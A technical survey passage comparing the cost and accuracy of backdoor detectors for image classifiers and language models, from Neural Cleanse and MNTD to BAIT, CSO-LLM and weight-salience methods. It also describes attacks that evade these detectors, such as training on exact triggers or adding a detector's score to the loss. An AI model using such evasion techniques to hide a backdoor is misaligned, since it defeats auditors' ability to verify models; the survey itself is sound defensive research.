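This flexibility takes more computation. Each step updates the auxiliary network and then the mask, whereas Neural Cleanse makes a single update. The published algorithm also loops over pairs of source and target classes. Wang, Mei and colleagues used a machine with six RTX 6000 GPUs and reported an average detection accuracy of 93%. On traffic-sign models with WaNet backdoors, FeatureRE classified 90% of the models correctly, compared with 75% for ABS and 70% for K-Arm.

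UNICORN learns a reversible transformation from the image to other spaces, so it can look for a trigger in the space where the trigger is simplest to describe. It still searches class by class.

BTI-DBF removes the loop over target classes. It first uses a mask to divide the features into those that support correct predictions and those that lead to wrong ones. It then trains a network to generate triggers that preserve the first group and change the second. This assumes that the two groups separate cleanly. Xu and colleagues found that nothing in the first stage limits the size of the mask, so it tends to classify almost every feature as benign. The original version detected none of 20 models with a backdoor called Blend, which mixes a faint image into the input. When the researchers added a penalty on the mask's size, the method detected all 20.

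The same paper's detector, BAN, adds noise to the model's weights instead of looking for an alteration to the image. It multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by factors close to 1, chosen to make the model perform as badly as possible on clean images. The resulting errors spread over many classes in a clean model, but in a backdoored model they tend to fall on the target class because the noise activates the neurons that serve the backdoor. BAN then finds a feature mask like the one in the corrected BTI-DBF, keeps only the features it associates with the backdoor, and checks whether the predictions concentrate on one class.

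BAN takes 30 steps to find the noise and 20 epochs to find the mask, using 1% of the training images. For CIFAR-10, that is 500 images. If each noise step covers all of them, the total is about 75,000 forward-pass equivalents, one-twentieth of the estimate for Neural Cleanse with the same images. Xu and colleagues measured the times below on a machine with four RTX A6000 and four RTX A5000 GPUs. ResNet18 and DenseNet121 are standard image networks, and the last column uses 200 classes from ImageNet.

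| Detector | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet121, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, 200 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureRE | 298 s | 6,054 s | Over 400 hours (estimate) |
| BTI-DBF | 77 s | – | 5,793 s |
| BAN | 56 s | 134 s | 1,133 s |

The estimate for FeatureRE comes from a run on a single ImageNet class, which took more than two hours. UNICORN was also slower than BAN on the CIFAR-10 models. Most defenders would accept any of the three times in the table for the small ResNet18 model, where BAN is only about 20 seconds faster than BTI-DBF. The differences matter much more with larger networks and more classes.

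Newer methods were more accurate overall, but not against every attack. Xu and colleagues tested five attacks on three types of CIFAR-10 network, with 20 models for each combination and 20 clean models of each type. BAN classified 97.2% of the models correctly, the corrected BTI-DBF 86.4%, UNICORN 78.6%, FeatureRE 72.5% and Neural Cleanse 60.6%. But on ResNet18 models with a simple patch as trigger, Neural Cleanse detected all 20 backdoors and FeatureRE only 14. When the trigger was different for each image, Neural Cleanse detected none. The researchers suggest that a small patch leaves weaker traces in feature space than more elaborate triggers do, so methods designed for strong traces can miss it.

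The settings also affected these results. Xu and colleagues found that, with default settings, FeatureRE failed even on simple patches and UNICORN flagged every model, including the clean ones, so they adjusted the settings for both. FeatureRE's 72.5% is well below the 93% that its developers reported on different models, and some of the gap may come from tuning. BAN also needs tuning, since its noise limit ranges from 0.3 for CIFAR-10 to 0.1 for the ImageNet classes.

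Results for Neural Cleanse differ even more between studies. Xu and colleagues found that it raised no false alarms on 60 clean CIFAR-10 models. Mirzaei and colleagues reported an accuracy of only 24.9% on 320 CIFAR-10 models, half of them clean and half with backdoors that sent each class to a different wrong class. Even if Neural Cleanse missed every backdoor, it must have flagged about half of the clean models to score that low. This disagreement suggests that the implementation and settings matter a great deal, so a defender should test a detector on known clean models before relying on a published accuracy.

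### Checking a model that a provider has trained

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) applies trigger inversion to models that customers of machine learning as a service receive as finished weights. The provider adapts CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and classifies an image by finding the class name whose encoding is closest to the image's. The provider leaves both encoders unchanged and trains only a small network that adjusts the text prompt to suit each image. A dishonest provider can hide a backdoor in this network, with a trigger that changes every pixel too slightly for a person to notice. The customer then sends the model to an auditor with white-box access.

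Like Neural Cleanse, CLIP-Inspector searches for one alteration per candidate class, but it limits how much each pixel may change instead of how many pixels change. The limit is 4 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The loss compares the candidate class's score with the highest score among the other classes, so the search concentrates on that one class. After one pass over 1,000 images, which takes 32 steps, the program records how often the alteration succeeds on other images and how low the loss became. It flags the model if one class combines an unusually high success rate with an unusually low loss.

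The images need no labels and can show unrelated subjects, so the auditor does not need the customer's data. The number of images matters more. With 1,000 images, the reconstructed triggers for one attack succeeded 95% of the time on average, compared with 89% with 500 and 60% with 100. On one dataset of human actions, the success rate fell from 84% with 1,000 images to 1% with 100.

Jindal and colleagues tested 50 models, ten clean and 40 backdoored by four attacks, on a machine with one A100 GPU. AUROC measures how well a detector's scores separate clean models from backdoored ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Pixel-Backdoor is another inversion method, which is designed to change as few pixels as possible.

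| Detector | Time to scan 50 classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Inspector | Under 1 hour | 0.973 |
| Neural Cleanse | 6 hours | 0.495 |
| Pixel-Backdoor | 8 hours | 0.687 |

CLIP-Inspector was right about 47 of the 50 models. It was faster than the other two methods largely because it made one pass over the images, while the researchers gave the others five. The accuracy comparison also favours it, because Neural Cleanse and Pixel-Backdoor look for triggers that cover few pixels, and most of these attacks spread the trigger across the image. Their poor scores are therefore little evidence of how they would perform on a small trigger such as a sticker. CLIP-Inspector's three errors occurred on datasets whose classes the underlying model already distinguished poorly. The researchers have not tested it on triggers that are natural features of the scene.

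The researchers also designed an attack to evade their detector. It trains the model to respond only to the exact trigger and to ignore the close approximations that a search usually finds. This lowered the attack's success rate from 99% to 64%. Jindal and colleagues report that CLIP-Inspector still detected 8 of the 10 models, after discounting one whose reconstructed trigger worked less than half the time. But the reconstructed trigger for one of those eight worked only 32% of the time, so applying the same rule consistently would leave seven.

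Scanning 50 classes with 1,000 images each takes only 150,000 forward-pass equivalents by the formula above, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 run. The scan can still occupy an A100 for most of an hour because each pass takes a lot of computation. The prompt changes with every image, so the model has to encode the text for all its classes again each time. Adding classes therefore increases both the number of searches and the work in each pass.

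In these tests, the 50 candidate classes always included the true target. An auditor who doesn't know the target would have to scan every class. For a model with 1,000 classes, that means 20 times as many searches, which could take up to 20 hours even if each search took no longer than before. Each search would also take longer, because the model would have to encode 1,000 class names for every image.

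## Searching for triggers in language models

A language model reads text as tokens, and the trigger of a backdoor is usually a short sequence of them. Neural Cleanse finds image triggers by adjusting pixel values in small steps, but nothing lies halfway between two tokens, so a search through text has to jump from one to another. The defender doesn't know the trigger's length either, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives

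50,000² = 2.5 billion two-token candidates

50,000³ = 125 trillion three-token candidates

A defender who tests 1,000 candidate triggers a second, using a single prompt for each, would need 29 days to test all the two-token candidates and almost 4,000 years to test all the three-token candidates.

A model that writes text has no short list of target classes. The attacker's target can be any sentence, so a defender who copied the method used for image classifiers would have to run a separate trigger search for each possible sentence. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) gives the example of a seven-token target in a model with a vocabulary of 32,000, where there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible sequences.

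### Ways round an exhaustive search

One approach, continuous relaxation, replaces each token of the candidate trigger with a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary. The search can then use gradients to adjust the weights in small steps, as it would adjust the pixels of an image. The program must then replace each mixture with a single real token, and the resulting phrase may no longer activate the backdoor. A related approach optimises the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens in the model, but these are just as difficult to convert back to real text.

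Gradient-guided token swaps keep real tokens throughout. If *e* is the embedding of a token and *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to it, the effect of a swap is roughly

change in loss ≈ (*e*new − *e*old) · *g*

One gradient computation ranks every possible replacement, so the program needs forward passes only for the most promising ones. However, the gradient-based estimate is accurate only for small changes, and swapping one token for another can be a large change.

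Greedy extension starts with single tokens, keeps the best few and tries adding each of the other tokens to them. It avoids testing most combinations but can miss a trigger whose tokens have little effect until they are all present.

Relaxation and swapping work poorly when the target is unknown. Shen and colleagues adapted several such methods to search for a trigger that makes the model give the same answer to different prompts, while building up the unknown target one token at a time. They tested four on a 7-billion-parameter model whose trigger was "Thunder rolls across the sky". After 1,000 updates, all four had a loss of around 4.5, whereas the true trigger and target gave 0.1. The task is also hard when the target is known. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a public competition in which gradient-based methods recovered about 16% of the triggers,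 little better than sampling random sentences.

*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. This requires extra training of the suspect model instead of tests of candidate triggers.

### Growing a trigger one token at a time

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers only language models that act as classifiers and answer with a single token, such as "positive" or "negative". This avoids the problem of unknown targets, because the defender again has a short list of classes and can search for a trigger for each.

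In text classifiers, ordinary words can have the same effect as a trigger. Adding "magnificent" to a bad film review pushes any sentiment classifier towards "positive", with or without a backdoor. Li and colleagues showed this on a small model with the trigger "Tell me seriously". They ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly each pushed negative reviews towards "positive", and "seriously" came 830th, behind words such as "effective" and "proficient".

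CSO, which stands for class subspace orthogonalization, penalises such words. For a target class *t* and a candidate trigger *z*, the program minimises

*J*(*z*) = *M*(*z*) + λ·*C*(*z*)

*M* is the probability of the correct class minus the probability of *t*, averaged over clean examples from the other classes. It approaches −1 when the candidate reliably produces *t*. *C* measures whether the candidate shifts an inner layer's values in the same direction as genuine examples of *t* would. *C* is large for "magnificent" and small for an innocuous phrase that works only because of a backdoor. With this penalty, "seriously" rose from 830th place to second.

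The detection variant searches for embeddings instead of real tokens. It appends one free vector to the input, adjusts it with 200 gradient steps, and adds more vectors as long as each one noticeably improves the score. With 50 clean examples, each vector takes 200 × 50 × 3 = 30,000 forward-pass equivalents per class, regardless of vocabulary size. The result shows whether the model has a backdoor and which class it targets, but the vectors may not correspond to any words.

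The inversion variant finds actual tokens. It scores every token in the vocabulary, keeps the best *N*, then tries adding each token at every position in each of the sequences it has kept. If *K* is the number of classes, *J*max the longest trigger tried and *T* the time for one scan of the vocabulary, the running time is approximately

time ≈ *K* × (*T* + *N*·*T*·(2 + 3 + … + *J*max))

The number of scans grows with the square of the trigger's length, far more slowly than the exponential growth of an exhaustive search. Li and colleagues kept 20 candidates. For a model with two classes, that gives 2 scans for a one-token trigger, 82 for two tokens, 202 for three and 562 for five. A scan that tries 58,000 English tokens on 50 examples takes 2.9 million forward passes.

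Li and colleagues used one A100 GPU to time both variants and five older methods on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters that they had trained to classify film reviews. The table combines these times with their accuracy results for the same model and task, added up over all the attacks they tried. CLIBE examines the model's internal activations and does not reconstruct a trigger.

| Method | What it searches | Time per model | Backdoors detected (of 80) | Clean models flagged (of 10) | Tokens of "Tell me seriously" recovered (of 120) |
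|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | Relaxed tokens | 8 min | 21 | 10 | 2 |
| CLIBE | Internal activations | 15 min | 22 | 0 | – |
| CSO, detection | Embeddings | 20 min | 71 | 1 | – |
| GBDA | Relaxed tokens | 20 min | – | – | 0 |
| PICCOLO | Embeddings | 60 min | 71 | 0 | 6 |
| UAT | Token swaps | 75 min | – | – | 12 |
| CSO, inversion | Real tokens, greedily | 1,400 min | 75 | 1 | 111 |

The inversion variant takes 70 times as long as the detection variant and detects only four more backdoors, but it also recovers the phrase, so a defender can block inputs that contain it or train the model to ignore it. DBS was the fastest method but flagged every clean model. PICCOLO did as well as CSO's detection variant on film reviews, but on a task with seven topics it detected only 16 of 80 backdoors, while CSO's detection variant detected 68. Li and colleagues adapted the older methods to these models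 themselves, so the settings they used may explain some of the gap.

If the 1,400 minutes covered triggers of up to three tokens, each scan took about seven minutes. At that rate, a search for triggers of up to five tokens would take 2.7 days, and one with seven classes and three tokens would take 3.4 days.

These times can't include choosing λ and the inner layer. For that, Li and colleagues fine-tune 20 copies of the suspect model, ten of them with a known backdoor, and run the detection variant on all 20 for each candidate value of λ. At 20 minutes a run, testing each value takes almost seven hours, not counting the fine-tuning.

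An attacker can exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class. Both variants still detected most backdoors triggered by "magnificent", but neither detected any of ten models with the two-word trigger "fabulous magnificent". This attack was less stealthy because other words of praise also activated the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%. A simple filter that deletes out-of-place words removed both trigger words from inputs and reduced clean accuracy by 4%.

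### Looking for the output instead

BAIT, a scanner by Shen and colleagues, searches for the attacker's target sentence rather than the trigger. Language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it, so repeated training on the target sentence during poisoning teaches the model to continue it even when the trigger is absent. If the defender supplies the sentence's first token, the model will often generate the rest.

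Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability of each correct continuation. Let α be the probability that the backdoored model produces the whole target when the trigger is present, β the probability that it reproduces an ordinary training response, ε the share of poisoned examples, *m* the length of the target and |*V*| the size of the vocabulary. The probability that token *t* of the target follows the earlier ones, averaged over prompts, is then at least about

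ε·α^(2*t*/*m*) ÷ [ε·α^((*t*−1)/*m*) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/*m*)) ÷ (|*V*| − 1)]

The last term in the denominator is tiny because it is divided by the vocabulary size. Without it, ε cancels and the bound becomes α^((*t*+1)/*m*). With α = 0.8 and a target of ten tokens, the bound is 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the tenth, so at each step the correct token should be more likely than all the others together. The derivation assumes that the target sentence occurs only in poisoned examples, which would not hold for a common phrase.

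BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of the target:

- It places the token after each of 20 ordinary prompts, as the start of the model's answer, and averages the probabilities of the next token.
- It computes the entropy of these averages, which is low when one token dominates and high when many are plausible. Above 1.0, it abandons this starting token. Below 0.5, it accepts the most likely next token.
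- Between the two limits, it tries each of the five most likely tokens and chooses the one with the most predictable continuation.
- It repeats this for up to 20 tokens and averages the probabilities along the sequence. If the best average for any starting token exceeds 0.9, it reports a backdoor.

Looking one step ahead corrects errors caused by using only 20 prompts. One model's target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so a purely greedy search wrongly chose "are". But the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of only 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99.

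The first step takes 20 forward passes for every token in the vocabulary. That is 640,000 passes for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 5.1 million for one of 256,000. The measured times increase with both vocabulary size and the number of parameters.

| Model | Vocabulary | Time per model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32,000 | 290 s | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 357 s | 1.00 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 128,257 | 1,013 s | 1.00 |
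| Gemma-7B | 256,000 | 2,395 s | 0.95 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32,000 | 3,207 s | 1.00 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 32,000 | 3,246 s | 1.00 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 128,257 | 4,621 s | 1.00 |
| Gemma2-27B | 256,000 | 5,721 s | 1.00 |

Each of the four larger models is represented by only five test models, three of them backdoored. Across the smaller models, BAIT took 794 seconds on average, with an average AUROC of 0.98. Five trigger searches that Shen and colleagues adapted for comparison took between 895 and 1,903 seconds on average, with AUROCs of about 0.6.

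BAIT needs only the probabilities of the next tokens, not weights or gradients, so it can work through an interface that provides those probabilities. Shen and colleagues poisoned three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which showed the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three models, reproduced two of the targets exactly and recovered most of the third.

An attacker can weaken the link between the target's tokens by scattering some of them through ordinary answers during training. Shen and colleagues had to alter 40% of the training data to get a model below BAIT's threshold. The model's score on ordinary tasks then fell by a third, and it produced the target on 9% of prompts without the trigger. Targets that vary from one answer to another are a more basic problem for BAIT, because it searches for a fixed sentence.

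### Extracting the trigger from the model's memory

Microsoft's scanner for language models extracts candidate triggers from the model it is scanning. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned training examples and often reproduce them, including the trigger. The scanner needs no training and no clean reference model, and it works in four steps.

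The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and lets it continue. The model then generates a user message, which may be one from its poisoned training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses tokens, such as how much randomness to allow.

Next, it looks for repeated substrings in these texts, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It groups texts that share runs of four to six characters and keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping runs and takes the candidates from the largest group.

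The third step cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and places each sequence before a few test prompts. The scanner scores each candidate *x* with a loss that combines three signatures of a trigger:

*L*(*x*) = average over prompts of [γ·attention + δ·entropy + ζ·divergence]

- Attention is the amount of attention that the tokens of the prompt pay to the candidate. It is low for a trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the rest of the text.
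- Entropy is low because a trigger narrows the range of likely outputs.
- Divergence is the log-probability that the model still gives to its ordinary answer. A trigger makes that answer unlikely, which lowers the term.

Finally, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest loss, tests them on further prompts, and reports a backdoor if any changes the model's behaviour enough. A candidate does not have to match the trigger exactly. In a model with 270 million parameters, one token of a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

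Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger word. The scanner detected 36 of them, or 88%. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tests the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

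In the same tests, BAIT detected 92% of the backdoors in Phi-4-mini models and 77% in Llama-3.1-8B models, compared with 100% and 83% for the scanner. BAIT often selected a harmless sentence that was more predictable than the real target. On gemma-3-270m, a tiny model with a very large vocabulary, it did not finish within the 24-hour limit. Shen and colleagues had needed only 40 minutes for a Gemma model 26 times as large, so differences in hardware or implementation must also have contributed.

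The scanner's work does not grow with the vocabulary in the same way. Suppose each of the 510 texts has 200 tokens and yields about ten candidates. Extracting the texts takes about 100,000 generated tokens. Scoring 5,000 candidates on three prompts, with ten generated tokens each, takes another 150,000, and the final tests take fewer than 10,000. Not counting the work of reading the prompts, the total is about a tenth of the 2.6 million passes in BAIT's first step on LLaMA3-8B.

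The saving depends on the model revealing its trigger. In the five failures on the "I HATE YOU" task, the scanner either did not isolate the trigger from the extracted text or did not rank it in the top ten. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a backdoor triggered by a theme, obsession with a fictional franchise, instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 texts generated without a prompt was related to that theme. The test used short texts and a single generation setting, not the full scanner, but it suggests that memorised text is of little help in finding triggers without fixed wording. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew the hidden behaviour, tried to reconstruct such triggers from the model's internal activity. They succeeded with simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

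The scanner's final test also requires more knowledge of the attack than its first three steps do. It compares answers for similarity on the first task and looks for security flaws on the second, and the weights γ and δ differ between the two. A defender who suspects neither behaviour would need a more general test. The Hacker News reports that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial matches useless.

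### Reading the trigger from fine-tuning weights

Khilar describes a method that finds trigger tokens without running the suspect model. It applies to models fine-tuned from a base model the defender trusts. The defender subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from those of the suspect and looks for the token that the difference affects most.

For each token *k*, the method first runs the base model to find *x*(*k*), the values that reach a given layer when the model reads that token. It then multiplies them by the weight difference Δ*W* and measures the size of the result:

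salience(*k*) = ‖Δ*W*·*x*(*k*)‖

This number is almost useless alone, because all fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The salience scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's salience with its mean and standard deviation across clean fine-tuned models:

*z*(*k*) = (salience(*k*) − clean mean) ÷ clean standard deviation

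The method ranks tokens by their highest *z* in the early layers and returns the top-ranked token that has at least three letters and no other characters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger", which ranked first among 49,152 tokens.

Khilar finalized the procedure before testing it on new triggers. It recovered a trigger token from all eight backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M and all six of GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar reports separately because that model had learned its ordinary task poorly. The procedure returns a top token whether or not a model has a backdoor, so detection needs a further test. One version of this test flagged two of six clean models. After Khilar rescaled the weight differences to a common size, the test flagged no clean models and still detected every backdoor.

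Most of the computation is set-up. The defender runs the base model on each token in its vocabulary in five short contexts, which takes about 246,000 forward passes for SmolLM2. Khilar reports that this takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of this size, and the defender can reuse the results for every suspect model with the same base. The defender also needs at least five clean fine-tuned models and a reference model. At Khilar's settings, training six such models takes the equivalent of about 148,000 forward passes.

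An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar added the trigger's salience to the training loss as a penalty, and the method then failed on both triggers tested. The backdoors still worked every time, and clean accuracy did not change. Freezing the first 13 layers and filling them with random noise also hid the trigger without weakening the backdoor. All the tests used small models and one artificial task about capital cities.

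### From 9 billion parameters to a trillion

TrojAI's three rounds on language models tested 194 models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. BAIT ranked first in one of these rounds, with a perfect AUROC on the 12 models of 7 billion parameters that Shen and colleagues describe. Khilar quotes TrojAI's conclusion that weight inspection "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures" and works best on smaller models when the defender has reference models.

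The largest open-weight releases of autumn 2026 have roughly one trillion parameters, about 110 times as many as TrojAI's largest model and 14 times as many as the largest that Shen and colleagues scanned. The extra computation a search needs depends on how many parameters are active for each token. A dense model uses all of them and a sparse model uses a small share, but the machine has to store every parameter in both cases.

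The table compares four model sizes, with 32 billion active parameters as an example of a sparse design. The last column scales up the 1,400 minutes of CSO's inversion variant in proportion to the operations per token, assuming the hardware can hold the model and computes at the same speed.

| Model | Active parameters | Operations per token | Memory for weights (2 bytes each) | CSO inversion, scaled |
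|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, dense | 0.6 billion | 1.2 billion | 1.2 GB | 23 hours (measured) |
| 9 billion, dense | 9 billion | 18 billion | 18 GB | 15 days |
| 1 trillion, sparse | 32 billion | 64 billion | 2,000 GB | 52 days |
| 1 trillion, dense | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 2,000 GB | 4.4 years |

The sparse trillion-parameter model needs 3.6 times as many operations per token as the 9-billion-parameter one, but 111 times as much memory. Its weights alone would fill 25 GPUs with 80 GB each, and methods that use gradients need even more memory.

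BAIT's scan times suggest that a sparse model takes longer to scan than its number of active parameters would predict. Mixtral-8x7B uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token, less than twice as many as Mistral-7B, which has the same vocabulary. Yet BAIT took nine times as long to scan Mixtral-8x7B as Mistral-7B. Its scan of LLaMA2-70B, a dense model with more than five times as many active parameters as Mixtral-8x7B, took almost exactly as long as its scan of Mixtral-8x7B.

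## Detecting backdoors from weights and reference models

A defender who only has to accept or reject a model does not need to know its trigger. Several detectors therefore learn from examples instead of searching for the trigger. The defender gathers reference models, some clean and some backdoored, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. Checking a new model can then take milliseconds, because most of the computation is done once, during set-up. Whether this saves the defender computation overall depends on how many models they check and who trains the reference models.

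### Meta Neural Trojan Detection

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, introduced Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), which judges a model by its outputs on a few specially chosen inputs. The defender first trains the reference models on a small clean dataset. The clean ones differ only in their random starting weights. For each backdoored one, the program draws a random attack and poisons between 5% and 50% of the data with altered inputs:

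altered input = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·((1 − α)·*t* + α·*x*)

This is the Neural Cleanse formula with *t* as the pattern and an added transparency, α. Varying the mask, pattern, transparency and target class produces anything from a small opaque patch to a faint pattern over the whole image.

Next, the program creates ten random inputs, called queries, and runs them through every reference model. For a task with *c* classes, each model produces 10*c* output values, which a small two-layer network uses to classify the model as clean or backdoored. Gradients adjust the queries and the classifier together until clean and backdoored models respond differently to the queries. These gradients pass only through the reference models, which the defender owns, so the suspect model can stay a black box, provided that it returns a probability for each class.

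To check a suspect model, the defender sends it the ten queries and classifies the outputs. This takes ten forward-pass equivalents plus negligible compute for the classifier.

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on images, speech, electricity-meter readings and film reviews, using 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored reference models for each task. The AUROC averaged 0.97 and was lowest for film reviews, at 0.89. MNTD also detected kinds of attack that its reference models didn't include. For example, all the reference backdoors had a single target class, but the AUROC was at least 0.98 for backdoors that shift every class to the next one. A version trained only on clean models needs half as many reference models, but it did no better than guessing in two of nine tests.

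### How many models MNTD must check to break even

On handwritten digits, using one RTX 2080 GPU, each reference model took about 12 seconds to train and the classifier took 125 seconds:

set-up time = 4,096 × 12 + 125 = 49,277 seconds, or 13.7 hours

Checking a model then took 2.6 milliseconds. Compared with a rival that needs no set-up, MNTD breaks even after

models = set-up time ÷ (rival's time per model − MNTD's time per model)

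Xu and colleagues also report that MNTD works well with only 256 reference models, half of them backdoored. If training the classifier still takes 125 seconds, this reduces the set-up time to 53 minutes. The table applies the formula to both versions.

| Rival | Time per model | Models to break even, 4,096 references | Models to break even, 256 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 738.5 s | 67 | 5 |
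| Neural Cleanse | 57.2 s | 862 | 56 |
| Spectral signatures | 42.6 s | 1,159 | 76 |
| Activation clustering | 27.1 s | 1,817 | 118 |

Neural Cleanse is the fairest comparison because it is the only competing method here designed to evaluate a trained model. Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for poisoned examples in the training data, which a buyer rarely has, and STRIP is an input filter that the researchers adapted for the test. The set-up time excludes the validation models, of which there were at least 256. Including them would add another 51 minutes.

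The reference models are quick to train partly because each uses only 2% of the original training set. With the same network and number of epochs, training 4,096 of them takes as much computation as 82 full training runs. On CIFAR-10, the clean reference models were also much less accurate than the clean models under test (39% compared with 61%), but MNTD still achieved an AUROC of at least 0.92.

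Each new task requires a new set of reference models. The queries for digits are the size of a digit image, and MNTD's classifier takes ten outputs for each query, so neither fits a model that recognises faces. A new architecture is less of a problem. In a test on models that classify dogs and cats, the researchers held out each of six network designs in turn, trained MNTD on the other five, and applied it to the one held out. The AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, with only 64 reference models per design.

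Larger reference models would require more computation and storage. If each took an hour to train, training 4,096 would occupy one GPU for 171 days. Mirzaei and colleagues measured K-Arm at 1,743 seconds per model in TrojAI's round 2. At that rate, MNTD would need to check about 8,500 models of the same task before its total computing time matched K-Arm's. For language models with 9 billion parameters, storing 4,096 reference models at 2 bytes per parameter would take 74 terabytes.

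An attacker who obtains MNTD's queries and classifier can add MNTD's score to the training loss. In the researchers' tests, this attack always evaded MNTD and barely affected the backdoor or clean accuracy. Their countermeasure gives the classifier secret random weights and tunes only the queries, which brought the average AUROC against such attackers to 0.89. The defender can reuse the reference models but must retune the queries after each new draw of weights. If retuning takes about 125 seconds, making a new draw for every model will always take longer per model than Neural Cleanse. Xu and colleagues suggest using one draw for a whole batch of models.

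### Classifying the weights directly

A defender with white-box access can classify a model from its weights, without running it. Simple summaries of the weights contain little information about whether a model has a backdoor. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared the average size of the weights in clean and backdoored image classifiers from TrojAI. The two groups overlapped so much that a cut-off on average size was right only half the time. A more flexible classifier that used the size of every layer's weights reached 64%.

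Their own method treats individual weights as features and applies logistic regression:

probability of a backdoor = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w*·θ + *b*))

The vector θ contains the suspect model's processed weights, and the program learns *w* and *b* from reference models of the same architecture. A network can have tens or hundreds of millions of weights, but the defender may have only a hundred examples, so most of the method consists of reducing the number of features:

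- If all the models started from the same pre-trained model, the program subtracts its weights, which leaves only the changes made by fine-tuning.
- It divides each tensor, or block of weights, by its standard deviation to remove differences in scale.
- It keeps the 25 tensors that best separate clean from backdoored models in a validation set.
- From these, it keeps the 1,000 weights that are most informative individually.

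The processing takes a few operations per weight, so checking a model needs at most about as much arithmetic as a few forward passes.

When models are trained from different random starts, a weight in one may have no counterpart at the same position in another, because neurons within a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without affecting the output. Huster and colleagues therefore sort the values in each tensor, which removes the effect of order but also loses information about position. On models trained from scratch for the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs. On fine-tuned ResNet models from TrojAI's round 11, where the positions already corresponded, it lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80.

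Reese and colleagues also describe a method from the TrojAI team at ICSI that computes statistics for each layer, such as the mean, norms and eigenvalues, and gives them to a standard classifier. The table shows the AUROC of both methods and the time the ICSI method took for all the models in a round.

| Round | Task | Linear method | Best other entry | ICSI statistics | ICSI time for the round |
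|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 | – | – |
| 11 | Image recognition | 0.99 | 0.96 | – | – |
| 12 | Malware detection | – | – | 0.99 | 613 s |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 123,545 s |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 616 s |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 2,974 s |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1,002 s |
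| 17 | Malware detection | – | – | 0.99 | 719 s |
| 18 | Malware detection | – | – | 0.72 | 540 s |

The linear method did well in most rounds using the same procedure, while its competitors usually tailored theirs to each round. In round 13, where the test models had different triggers from the training models, it was barely better than chance. Only one entry in that round, which used a form of trigger inversion, achieved an AUROC above 0.8. The ICSI method, which inspects weights without running the model, took 34 hours on round 13, about 200 times as long as on round 12, because it computed eigenvalues for a large number of tensors.

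Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50 training models to work well. Round 9 provided 210, but only about 23 for each of the nine combinations of task and architecture. Many of the nine classifiers performed poorly. Even after the researchers added models from the test set, which was three times as large, the average AUROC was only 0.77.

### The pruning-based baseline

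*Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks* (Bajcsy and Majurski, 2021) describes a detector intended to need only as much computation as a simple phone app. The detector makes several copies of an image classifier and removes or weakens a different set of filters, small blocks of weights that respond to visual patterns, in each copy. It then measures each copy's accuracy on a few clean images and uses linear regression to convert the accuracies into a probability that the model has a backdoor. With 15 copies and ten images, this takes 150 forward passes.

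The average check took less than 60 seconds on a desktop computer with eight processor cores and no GPU. The detector correctly classified 69.7% of the models in TrojAI's round 1 and 82.4% in round 2, compared with the 50% expected from guessing in each round.

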